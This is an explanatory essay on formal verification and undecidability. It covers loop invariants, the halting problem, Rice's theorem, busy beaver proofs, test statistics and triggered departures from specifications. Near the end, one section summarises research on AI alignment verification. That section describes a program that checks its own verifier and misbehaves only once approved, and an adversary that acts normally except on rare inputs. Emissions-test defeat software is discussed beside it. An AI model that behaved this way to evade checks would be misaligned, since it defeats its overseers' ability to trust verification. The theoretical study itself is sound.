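# Why the behaviour of arbitrary programs cannot be proved, and what can be proved instead

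## What does it mean to prove something about a program's behaviour?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that deals with proving mathematically that a program does what its designers require. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extended this limit to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Engineers still prove things about particular programs, including some large ones. Explaining why this is compatible with the limits requires some definitions.

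Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, describe the central task as determining whether a given software system S satisfies a given specification H.

### Programs, functions and specifications

A program is a text. Running it computes a function, which pairs each input with an output, or with nothing if the run never ends. Different texts can compute the same function. For example, one program can add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, and both return the same answer for every whole number n from 0 up. "Contains no loop" is true only of the second program, so it is a property of the text. "Never outputs a negative number" must be true of both if it is true of either, because it depends only on the function. Properties of this second kind are called behavioural, though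 many authors write "semantic". Anyone can check whether a program contains a loop by reading it, but a claim about its behaviour also covers runs that nobody has made yet.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. It usually has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the result. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R, where P is the precondition, Q is the program and R is the postcondition. It means that if P holds before Q starts, R holds when Q finishes. For the summing program, P could be "n is a whole number, 0 or more" and R "the result is n(n + 1)/2". A weaker R, such as "the result is not negative", also gives a legitimate specification. Whether a specification captures what people wanted is a separate problem, discussed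 in a later section.

Running the summing program on 10 and getting 55 shows that it gives the right answer for 10. Hoare described programmers as trying a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believing the program will always work. Symons and Horner consider a program of 1,000 lines, short by modern standards, with a two-way branch every ten lines. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, about 10³⁰, and any practical set of tests exercises only a tiny fraction of them. A proof, by contrast, covers every input that the precondition allows.

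### A proof about a loop

Here is the summing program in full.

```
i := 0
s := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The loop may run five or five billion times, so a proof cannot go through it pass by pass. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that holds at every pass. Here, the invariant is that after i passes, s = i(i + 1)/2 and i is at most n.

At the start, i and s are both 0. The formula gives 0 × 1/2 = 0, which matches s, and 0 is at most n because the precondition requires it.

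Now suppose the invariant holds and the loop makes another pass. The pass raises i to i + 1 and then adds this new value to s. The sum becomes i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The loop only makes a pass when i < n, so the new value of i is still at most n. One pass therefore preserves the invariant, and so does any number of passes.

When the loop ends, the test i < n has failed, so i is at least n. It is also at most n by the invariant. So i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2, which is the postcondition.

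Without the precondition, the proof fails at the starting claim that 0 is at most n. If n is −3, that claim is false, and the program returns 0 while the formula gives 3.

So far the argument shows only that the answer is right if the loop stops. The standard name for this is partial correctness, while total correctness also requires that the program stops (Apt and Olderog, 2019, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*). The proof extends to total correctness because n − i starts at n, falls by 1 on each pass and cannot go below 0, so the loop must stop.

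The "if" means that a program can satisfy such a statement without ever finishing. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, keeping a remainder r and a quotient q, with the invariant x = r + y × q. He proved, with no precondition, that on completion the invariant holds and r is smaller than y. But as Apt and Olderog point out, when y = 0 the program keeps subtracting zero and never finishes. The theorem remains true in that case because it concerns only runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged this and called such correctness "conditional".

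The summing proof also assumed whole numbers of unlimited size. Hoare listed three things a computer may do when a result is too big: abandon the run, stick at the largest number it can represent, or wrap round to zero and continue from there. On a toy computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, adding 1, 2 and 3 gives no answer under the first convention, 3 under the second and 2 under the third, instead of the correct total, 6. A proof for a real machine needs a further precondition that the total is within the range the machine can represent.

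The method goes back to a talk that Turing gave in Cambridge on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer. In *Checking a large routine*, Turing (1949) compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If the total of each column is written down, the checker can verify the columns one at a time. Turing proposed that programmers likewise write down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points, plus a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. His example computed factorials using only addition. Apt and Olderog note that he gave no invariants for its two loops. Filliâtre supplies them in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, a version for Why3, which is a modern tool for checking annotated programs.

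Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to every arrow of a flowchart, such as one that sums a list of n numbers, and argued by induction on the number of steps executed. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, treats this method as a rediscovery of Turing's idea eighteen years later. Hoare then moved the method from flowcharts to program text, with a rule for each construct of a small language. His rule for loops has the same pattern as the proof above: if one pass preserves P whenever the loop's condition is true, then the whole loop preserves P, and the condition is false when the loop ends.

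### Turing machines, decidability and soundness

Proving that no procedure exists for a task requires a definition of "procedure". The standard one is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules, one for each of the machine's "states". Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* gives an example: if the cell holds a 0, the machine replaces it with a 1, moves one cell right and switches to rule C. One special rule makes the machine halt. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any other machine from a description of it. Modern general-purpose programming languages are equivalent in power to a universal machine, so a theorem about all Turing machines also applies to all programs in those languages.

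A question about programs is decidable if one Turing machine halts with the right yes or no answer on every valid input (the definition used in Shiraishi 2026, *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*). "Does this program stop within a thousand steps on input 5?" is decidable because we can run the program for a thousand steps and see. Without the limit, "does this program ever stop on input 5?" is only semi-decidable. If the program stops, running it will eventually show this, but if it never stops, we wait forever and can at no point rule out that it will stop later. The halting problem is the general version of this question, for any program and any input.

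These words apply to families of questions. Poonen (2012) observes in *Undecidable problems* that a single yes-or-no question is always decidable in a trivial way, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

A method that cannot answer every case may still be useful if its answers are reliable. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that examine a Turing machine and output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. A simple one might run the machine for a million steps and report HALT if it stops, NONHALT if the tape, the head and the current rule return exactly to an earlier arrangement, and UNKNOWN otherwise. This method is sound, meaning that it never certifies something false. A complete method would certify every case in which the property is true, but this one answers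 UNKNOWN for a machine that moves right forever without repeating an arrangement. A program that answers NONHALT to everything is complete, since it certifies every machine that runs forever, but it is useless because it gives the same answer for machines that halt.

Proof systems can be sound or complete in the same way. Hoare's rules are sound, but Apt and Olderog explain why adding axioms cannot make them complete. Proofs about programs rely on facts about whole numbers, and no mechanical procedure can list every true statement of arithmetic without also listing false ones. The computer scientist Stephen Cook showed that, for simple loop programs, this is the only obstacle. If we can assume every true statement of arithmetic, Hoare's rules prove every true claim of partial correctness about such programs.

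### Three meanings of "it cannot be proved"

Someone who says that a program's good behaviour "cannot be proved" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim may be that no single procedure works for all programs. This is what undecidability means, and it leaves open whether a particular program's behaviour can be proved. One example is the "busy beaver" value S(5), the largest number of steps that a five-state Turing machine can take on a blank tape before halting. Finding it requires determining whether each five-state machine halts. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the conjectured value, 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). After discarding redundant machines, they had 181,385,789 left to settle. No procedure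 can decide halting for every machine, so they built a series of specialised deciders and wrote individual proofs for the 13 machines that these could not settle. They verified the full proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof.

A second possible claim is that a given proof system has no proof for this program. The usual example is for ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 215-state machine from October 2026 that works through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this. Such a proof would establish ZF's own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do. (The first explicit machine of this type, from Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small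 Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), had 7,910 states.) This obstacle depends on the axioms. Adding "ZF is consistent" as an axiom makes the proof easy, though a doubter may then question that axiom.

For any trustworthy proof system, there are programs for which it can neither prove nor refute "this program halts". Poonen derives this from the undecidability of the halting problem. If the system could prove or refute the statement for every program, a procedure could decide the halting problem by listing all the system's proofs until it reached the relevant one, but no procedure can decide the halting problem. There must be infinitely many such programs, because a procedure could handle a finite number of exceptions from a table.

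The reverse inference fails because a decidable question can still have instances whose answers a given set of axioms cannot prove. Shiraishi studied grids of interacting quantum particles and asked whether, at every grid size, some state of the whole grid minimises the energy of each local interaction at once. If the number of basic states per particle is fixed, checking one sufficiently large finite grid settles the answer for all sizes, so the question is decidable. But he constructed a system for which the answer is yes and ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice), if consistent, cannot prove it. A sufficient grid size exists, but ZFC cannot prove for that system that any particular size is large enough.

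The remaining claim is that a proof exists but would take too long to find. If the thousand-line program discussed earlier has finitely many inputs and always stops, running it on all of them would amount to a proof. But with 10³⁰ paths to exercise, this would take more than thirty trillion years at a billion runs a second.

The effort a proof takes depends on the method, however, and methods improve. One of the 13 leftover five-state machines settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. No computer could run it that far, but Blanchard and colleagues proved that it never halts. The proof for another of the 13 took almost 7,000 lines of Coq. Such work is getting easier. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reported that an AI model had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the formal proof of the four-state value, and that 70% of its proofs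 were shorter than the originals.

It can be hard to know which obstacle is preventing a proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes a six-state machine called Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a number puzzle resembling the unsolved Collatz conjecture. If Antihydra halts, running it for long enough will prove it. If it runs forever, a proof may exist that nobody has yet had the ingenuity or computing time to find, or the usual axioms may be too weak to prove it.

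## Why can no procedure decide behaviour for every program?

A procedure that decided the halting problem would settle whether Antihydra ever halts, along with many conjectures in mathematics. If a computer can check a conjecture for each whole number separately, a program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on and stop at the first counterexample. The conjecture is true exactly when that program runs forever. However, a short argument shows that no procedure can decide the halting problem.

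### The halting problem

Suppose somebody offers a decider H. It takes the text of a program p and an input x, always stops, and outputs "stops" if p stops on x and "runs forever" if it does not. A program's text is a string of symbols like any other, so a program can take another program's text as input, or even its own. Using H, we can write this program:

```
Contrary(p):
    if H(p, p) = "stops" then
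        loop forever
    else
        stop
```

When Contrary runs on its own text, it first computes H(Contrary, Contrary), which is H's answer to whether this run will stop. If the answer is "stops", Contrary loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. Both answers are wrong and H has no other possible output, so H is not a correct decider. The argument does not depend on how H works, so it applies to every proposed decider.

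For example, suppose H runs p on x for up to a million steps, then outputs "stops" if p has stopped and "runs forever" if it has not. When H simulates Contrary on its own text, the simulated run begins with its own call to H, which uses up the whole million steps. H reaches its limit and outputs "runs forever", and then Contrary stops. Raising the limit to a billion does not help, because Contrary contains a copy of H and takes longer to run when H does. Adding a special case for this program does not help either, because that produces a new decider, from which we can build a new Contrary.

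In his 1936 paper, Turing dealt with questions closely related to the halting problem, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, but he did not use the word "halting". The name "halting problem" seems to come from lectures that the logician Martin Davis gave in 1952.

Halting is semi-decidable, but running forever is not. Suppose some procedure stopped exactly when its input was a program that runs forever. We could run this procedure alongside the program, one step of each in turn. One of the two would eventually stop, and by seeing which one, we could decide whether the program halts. No procedure can do that for every program. The proofs below repeatedly use the fact that running forever is not semi-decidable.

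### Rice's theorem

In his doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University in 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behaviour in general. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the theorem for sets of numbers that programs list. Textbooks now usually state it for the functions that programs compute:

Let P be a property of programs such that

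- any two programs that compute the same function either both have P or both lack it (P is behavioural), and
- at least one program has P and at least one lacks it (P is non-trivial).

Then no procedure can take any program and always stop with the right answer to whether that program has P.

Take the property "never prints the word FIRE, whatever the input", where what a program prints is its output. The property is behavioural because it depends only on outputs, and non-trivial because a program that prints HELLO has it and a program that prints FIRE lacks it. To show that it is undecidable, take any program M and any input x, and write this:

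```
Alarm(n):
    run M on x, discarding anything it prints
    print "FIRE"
```

The text of Alarm includes M and x, so each pair gives a different Alarm. If M stops on x, Alarm goes on to its second line and prints FIRE for every n. If M runs forever on x, Alarm never reaches that line and prints nothing. Alarm has to discard M's own output because M might print FIRE and then run forever. A procedure that decided whether programs ever print FIRE could also decide whether M stops on x, because we could give it the text of Alarm and read off the answer without running Alarm. Since no procedure can decide halting for every M and x, no procedure can decide the FIRE property for every program.

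The general proof replaces the second line. Let Idle be a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose that Idle lacks P and another program, Good, has it. A new program runs M on x, then runs Good on n and outputs the result. If M stops on x, the new program computes the same function as Good, so it has P. If M runs forever, it computes the same function as Idle, so it lacks P. A procedure that decided P would therefore again decide whether M stops on x. If Idle has P, as in the FIRE example, the same argument works with a program that lacks P in place of Good.

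It might seem that the trouble comes from allowing programs that run forever. But suppose we consider only programs that are guaranteed to stop on every input, such as this one:

```
Delayed(n):
    run M on x for at most n steps, discarding anything it prints
    if M stopped within those steps then print "FIRE"
    else print "OK"
```

Delayed always stops, and it prints FIRE on some input exactly when M stops on x, so the FIRE property is undecidable even for programs that always stop. Rice proved more generally that, for such programs, no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of the set of all their outputs. He noted that the same holds for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute when each loop's number of passes is fixed before the loop begins. Knowing that a program always stops does help with questions about a single input. For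 example, we can find out whether it outputs 55 on input 10 by running it.

### What the theorem leaves out

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A search can decide whether the text contains the word FIRE, but the result is poor evidence of whether the program prints it, because a program can build the word by joining "FI" to "RE", or contain it in a line that never runs.

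Rice's theorem also does not cover trivial properties. Solving the halting problem, for example, is a behavioural property that no program has, so a procedure that always answers "no" decides it correctly.

Properties of how a program computes its result are more complicated, because two programs can compute the same function in very different ways. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, give the example of whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which can be decided by running it for seven steps. Whether a machine stops within 100 steps on every input is also decidable, although there are infinitely many inputs. In 100 steps a one-tape Turing machine can read at most the first 100 symbols of its input, so trying every input of up to 100 symbols is enough.

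The answer changes when the time limit grows with the input. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2013) proves that a procedure can decide whether a one-tape machine always keeps within a limit of the form Cn + D, where n is the length of the input and C and D are fixed numbers. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (Gajser, 2013) explains that checking sufficiently short inputs is enough, but that essentially all other questions of this kind are undecidable. For machines with several tapes, the question is undecidable even for limits of the form Cn + D. The idea behind Delayed suggests why. With a second tape, a machine can simulate n steps of M while it reads an input of length n, and then waste a lot of time if M has stopped.

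Other undecidable properties concern what happens in the middle of a run. The summing program had the invariant s = i(i + 1)/2, but no procedure can check every proposed invariant for every program. *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) discusses a result by Müller-Olm and Seidl that no procedure can decide whether a simple equation such as 2x − 3y = 1 always holds at a given point in a program, even when the program's assignments and tests are simple linear ones. The paper extends Rice's theorem to a wide class of such properties, including how a program's running time grows. Its conditions do not cover some others, such as the number of different variables that a program accesses during a run.

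Whether Rice's theorem covers a property can also depend on what counts as behaviour. Hemaspaandra and Rothe define a machine's behaviour as the set of inputs it accepts. Rejecting an input and running forever on it then count as the same behaviour, so the theorem does not directly cover "runs forever on some input". The theorem does cover this property if behaviour is defined as the function a program computes, and the property is undecidable under either definition.

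### What running a program can establish

If a program prints FIRE on some input, we can find this out by running it. We run it for one step on input 0, then for two steps each on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps each on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. We limit the steps because the program may run forever on input 0, and we would then never try the others. This way we eventually reach every step of every run, so if the program ever prints FIRE, we will see it.

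If the program never prints FIRE, this search runs forever, and we can never conclude from it that FIRE won't be printed later. No procedure can confirm the absence of FIRE for every program that never prints it. If one existed, we could run it alongside the search, and one of the two would always finish, so we could decide for every program whether it prints FIRE.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes exactly which properties a procedure can confirm. The main idea is in Rice's 1953 paper, where he considered choosing a list of finite sets, running every program, and picking out a program as soon as its outputs included one of those sets. Rice conjectured correctly that no method of confirming a property could be more general than this. For functions, the theorem, now also named after Norman Shapiro, says that if a behavioural property is semi-decidable, then a function has the property exactly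 when some finite part of it does. A finite part consists of finitely many of the function's input–output pairs, with no output for any other input.

In the first half of the proof, we suppose that a computable function f has a semi-decidable property but no finite part of f has it. For any program M and input x, we can write a new program that, on input n, runs M on x for n steps. If M has stopped by then, the new program loops forever; otherwise, it computes f(n). If M runs forever, the new program computes f and has the property. If M stops after k steps, the new program can give outputs only on inputs below k, so it computes a finite part of f and lacks the property. A procedure that confirms the property would therefore also confirm that M runs forever, and no procedure can do that for every M and x.

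For the second half, suppose that a finite part of f has the property but f itself lacks it. We can write a program that, on input n, looks for n in a table of the finite part and, in parallel, runs M on x and then computes f(n). It outputs whichever result comes first, and the two can never disagree. If M runs forever, the program computes only the finite part and has the property. If M stops, the program computes all of f and lacks the property. Confirming that the program has the property would therefore again confirm that M runs forever.

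The table applies the theorem to some kinds of property that appear in specifications. The last two rows hold under the assumptions that a computer can check the precondition and postcondition for any given input and output, that the precondition allows infinitely many inputs, and that the postcondition rules out some outputs.

| Property | Can one procedure confirm it whenever it is true? | Can one procedure refute it whenever it is false? |
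|---|---|---|
| Outputs 55 on input 10 | Yes | No |
| Never prints FIRE | No | Yes |
| Stops on every input | No | No |
| Is partially correct | No | Yes |
| Is totally correct | No | No |

A program violates partial correctness by giving a wrong answer, which shows up after finitely many steps. It can violate total correctness just by never answering, and no finite run can distinguish this from a slow answer. We therefore cannot always refute even a claim like "outputs 55 on input 10" by running the program, because it may still be running when we stop.

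A person verifying a program can read its text as well as run it. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) showed, in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, that the only additional information the text gives about the function is an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. (Any program that computes the function provides such a bound, since the shortest one cannot be longer.) This bound sometimes makes a difference. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Friedberg found that, for programs that always stop, a procedure can confirm some properties from the text that it cannot confirm just by running the programs. However, Hoyrup and Rojas's result concerns procedures that must work for every program that computes a given function. A verifier that is allowed to give up on some programs can learn a lot from the text of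 others, as in the proof about the summing loop.

### Programs that a proof system cannot settle

Poonen's argument showed that no trustworthy proof system can settle, for every program, whether it halts. For any such system, a similar argument can produce a specific program that runs forever, although the system cannot prove that it does.

Suppose a proof system is sound and a computer can list all its proofs. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, runs a program M on an input x while searching the list for a proof that M never stops on x. If the system had such a proof for every program that runs forever, either the run or the search would always finish, and the method would decide halting. No method can do that, so some program runs forever on some input without the system being able to prove it.

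The following program is an example:

```
Searcher(p):
    go through the system's proofs one by one
    if one of them proves "p never stops on input p" then stop
```

Suppose the system has a proof that Searcher never stops when run on its own text. During that run, Searcher would eventually find the proof and stop, so the system would have proved something false. Since the system is sound, it has no such proof. Searcher therefore runs forever on its own text, and the system cannot prove this.

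The system cannot repeat our proof that Searcher runs forever, because it cannot prove the assumption behind it. We assumed that the system is sound, but it is enough to assume that it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If the system could prove its own consistency, it could repeat our argument and prove that Searcher runs forever, which we know it cannot do. Avigad derives Gödel's theorem about consistency in this way.

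Consistency is enough here because if M stops on x, even a fairly weak system can prove that it does, since the finite run, written out step by step, is a proof. A system that also proved that M never stops on x would be inconsistent. So when a consistent system of this kind proves that a program never stops, or never prints FIRE, the claim is true.

A consistent system can prove that a program stops when the program actually runs forever. An example follows from a discussion in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose a consistent system is enlarged with the false axiom "the original system is inconsistent". The enlarged system is still consistent, because the original system cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. But the enlarged system proves that a program searching the original system for a contradiction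 will eventually stop, although there is no contradiction for the program to find.

For any given sound proof system, there is also a program that stops on every input, but the system cannot prove that it does. Avigad constructs one by numbering the system's proofs. On input i, the program reads proof number i. If that proof establishes that some program Q stops on every input, the program runs Q on i and adds 1 to the result. Otherwise, it outputs 1. Because the system is sound, every such Q stops, so Avigad's program always stops too. If the system could prove this, say in proof number 500, then on input 500 the program would have to output its own output plus 1, which is impossible.

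### The order of the quantifiers

Turing proved that for every procedure there is a program on which it fails to decide halting. The program can depend on the procedure, so this does not mean that every procedure fails on the same program. A program on which one procedure fails may be easy for another. For example, the million-step decider gives the wrong answer about the Contrary built from it, but running that Contrary for somewhat longer proves that it stops.

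Rice's theorem has the same form. Consider this program:

```
Hello(n):
    print "HELLO"
```

A program whose only instruction is to print HELLO has no loops and does not depend on its input n. It always prints HELLO and stops, so it never prints FIRE. This is a complete proof covering infinitely many inputs. It is compatible with Rice's theorem, which rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

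Even for a function this simple, however, some programs that compute it are much harder to prove things about. Choose a consistent proof system, such as the ZF axioms if they are consistent, and consider this program:

```
Checker(n):
    look at the system's first n proofs
    if one of them proves 0 = 1 then print "FIRE"
    else print "HELLO"
```

Since the system is consistent, no proof of 0 = 1 exists, and Checker prints HELLO on every input, just as Hello does. The system can prove that Hello never prints FIRE. Proving the same of Checker would amount to proving that the system is consistent, which the system cannot do. Whether a proof exists in a given system therefore depends on a program's code as well as its behaviour. Someone who has to judge arbitrary programs may be given Checker, even though a programmer who wanted a proof could have written Hello instead.

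## How can a program follow its specification until a trigger and then depart from it?

If the proof system that Checker searches is consistent, Checker prints HELLO on every input. If the system instead contains a contradiction, and the first proof of 0 = 1 is number 10⁴⁰, Checker prints HELLO for every n below 10⁴⁰ and FIRE from there on. No computer could check that many proofs, so running Checker would never show which case holds.

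Programs can depart from their specifications in this way for many other reasons. The general form is:

```
Triggered(x):
    if T then
        do B
    else
        do what the specification asks
```

T is the trigger, a condition on the input, the time or the program's internal state. B is any behaviour that the specification forbids. (Behaviour that the specification doesn't cover is a different problem, because it doesn't violate the specification.) As long as T is false, the program Triggered behaves exactly like a correct program. How hard it is to find the departure depends mostly on T.

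### What the trigger can depend on

The simplest trigger is a single input. Suppose x is a 64-bit number, with 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible values, and T is "x = 7,310,552,908,164,437,021". If the program stops on every input, an exhaustive check will find the bad one. At a billion inputs a second, this takes up to 585 years on one machine, or seven months on a thousand. If x has 128 bits, the thousand machines need about 10¹⁹ years.

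T can also be a date or a count, such as "the year is 2031 or later" or "this is the billionth time the program has run". With the date trigger, a tester who tries every x during 2030 will find nothing wrong. An exhaustive check has to treat the clock or counter as another input and try each of its values with every x. With a 64-bit x and a 32-bit clock, there are 2⁹⁶ combinations, about 8 × 10²⁸. The check is still finite, but the tester also has to know that the program reads the clock and be able to change it.

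Carmakers have sold cars with triggers of this kind. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues examined the engine software of the diesel Fiat 500X. The car traps nitrogen oxides in a catalyst, which it has to purge regularly. They found that the software purges the catalyst less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds have passed since the engine started. The European laboratory test of the time took about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had said in 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, but software can behave differently after a test without such a mechanism if its timer runs longer than the test.

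The hardest triggers depend on a computation with no time limit. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, takes any program P and builds a program that runs P and then infects a file. This is the Alarm program with an infection in place of FIRE. The trigger T is that P has stopped.

An exhaustive check cannot rule out a trigger like this one, even in principle, because the run may never end or, in programs like Delayed, there are infinitely many inputs to try. In both cases, anyone can read the trigger and the line that infects the file, but it is hard to find out whether the program ever reaches that line.

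### What a run of passed tests establishes

Since exhaustive checks are rarely practical, testers usually try a sample of inputs. If one input among 2⁶⁴ is bad, a billion different random tests find it with probability 10⁹/2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 100 billion. Running a billion different tests every second for a year would raise the probability to only about 1 in 585.

In practice, testers do not know how many inputs are bad, and want to infer something about this from the tests that passed. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen test fails. If the tests are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. We can find the value of p at which its probability falls to 5%:

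(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. After N passes and no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. This means that if the true rate were higher, N passes in a row would occur less than one time in twenty.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons and credited it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. In several series of keyhole operations, no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. These records were still compatible with rates as high as 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The approximation is good even for small samples, giving 15% for 20 patients when the exact figure is 14%.

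After a billion passes, the rule puts the failure rate at no more than 3 in a billion, which still allows up to about 55 billion bad inputs out of 2⁶⁴. To bring the bound down to a single bad input, we would need 3 × 2⁶⁴ random tests, three times as many as there are inputs. Random sampling repeats inputs, so it would take less work to try every input once.

The bound also covers only inputs chosen the way the testers chose theirs. If they draw only numbers below a million, they can never draw 7,310,552,908,164,437,021, so p is 0 even if the program fails on that number. The bound is correct for numbers below a million but does not cover the rest. Similarly, tests run only in 2030 cannot detect a trigger set for 2031. And somebody who knows the bad input can enter it as often as they like, so a program that fails on one random input in 2⁶⁴ may fail every time for that person.

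The difference between test and use can be mundane. Contag and colleagues recount that from 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a richer mixture of fuel when the air conditioning was on. The richer mixture addressed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so no number of them would have detected the excess.

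### Programs that run their own verifier

A verifier that reads a program's text is not limited to a sample of inputs, but a program can run that verifier on its own text and use the verdict as the trigger.

Cohen (1984) applied this idea in *Cure of Computer Viruses* to viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Suppose a procedure D can tell whether any given program is a virus. Cohen's "contradictory virus" runs D on its own text and infects other programs only if D returns "not a virus", so D is wrong either way.

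Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, used the same argument for AI systems, and published a revised version as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that somebody has already written the specification as a "judge", a program that takes any input and output and returns whether the output is acceptable. They then suppose that a verifier V can tell, for any program, whether the judge would accept its output on every input. In simplified form, the program that defeats V is:

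```
Defiant(x):
    if V(Defiant) = "always acceptable" then
        output something unacceptable
    else
        output something acceptable
```

A program can obtain its own text, for example by copying it from the part of memory that holds its code. Melo and colleagues describe an adversary that is less blatant than Defiant. It behaves like an ordinary model on most inputs, but if V approves it, it gives an unacceptable output on at least one. Testers who sampled its outputs could easily miss that one.

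Defiant is the earlier program Contrary, with acceptable output in place of halting. Suppose the verifier V always stops and is sound. V cannot certify Defiant, because Defiant would then violate its specification and the certificate would be false. So V must return some other answer, such as "unknown". Defiant then takes its second branch on every input, and all its outputs are acceptable. V's only shortcoming in this case is that it fails to certify a correct program. Somebody who runs only certified programs cannot use Defiant, and Defiant does harm only if V is unsound.

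Defiant is also a problem only for the verifier it contains. Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it. His example virus begins with the line 1234567, so a scheme could refuse to run any program that begins with that line. But an attacker who knows about the scheme can change the line to 123456.

### Departures that nobody planned

The triggers described so far were deliberate, but Stephen Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, found departures of the same kind in programs that nobody had designed. He listed every Turing machine up to a small size, put a number n on the tape in binary, and ran each machine until its head moved to the right of where it had started. He then looked for machines that left n + 1 on the tape.

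Of the roughly four billion machines with four states, more than nine million compute n + 1. Others come close. One gives the right answer for every n from 0 to 62, and then returns 72 at 63. Wolfram found similar cases for other specifications:

| Specification | States, where given | First violation | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output n + 1 | 3 | n = 15 | Outputs 20 |
| Output n + 1 | 4 | n = 63 | Outputs 72 |
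| Output an even number | | n = 32 | Outputs 9 |
| Use a limited amount of tape | | n = 42 | Uses more and more tape forever |
| Stop with an answer | | n = 151 | Enters an infinite loop |

A simpler machine, with three states, computes n + 1 correctly from 0 to 6 but returns 9 at 7. To carry when adding 1 in binary, its head moves left, turning 1s into 0s until it reaches a 0, turns that into a 1, and then returns to the right. On most numbers, the return trip changes nothing. On numbers whose binary form ends in 111, such as 7 and 15, the head makes extra movements on the way back and writes wrong digits. The machine has only six rules, one for each combination of state and symbol, and none of them tests for 7 or 111, so the trigger comes from the way the rules interact.

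Among machines with two, three and four states, the near misses that last longest first go wrong at 3, 15 and 63 respectively. These numbers fit the formula 2^(2(s − 1)) − 1, where s is the number of states. The formula predicts 255 for five states, but three cases are weak evidence for it, since Wolfram's own machines show that a pattern can hold for several cases and then fail.

Some mathematical patterns hold for a long time before they fail. If we factor xⁿ − 1 as far as possible into polynomials with whole-number coefficients, every coefficient is 0, 1 or −1 until n reaches 105, when one of size 2 appears. If we count the primes in order, those that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 outnumber those that leave remainder 1 until the 23,338,590,792nd prime, when the lead changes. Someone applying the rule of three just before that point would have had more than 23 billion primes without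 an exception, but these were the first primes, not a random sample of all primes.

Wolfram's enumeration shows that very small programs can depart from their specifications late without anyone intending it. It does not show how common this is in ordinary software, because people do not choose their programs from a list of all possible ones, and even on Wolfram's list, the machines that fail latest are very rare.

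### Two programs with the same record

Suppose somebody tests the four-state machine on every number from 0 to 62. It gives 63 right answers, the same ones a correct machine would give, so we cannot tell from the answers which machine produced them.

Usually many more than two functions fit the same test results. A program that answers yes or no to a 3-bit input has eight possible inputs. After five successful tests, it could still give either answer to each of the three remaining inputs, so eight different functions fit the results, and only one of them is correct on every input. Each further successful test halves the number of candidates, so it takes all eight tests to narrow them to one.

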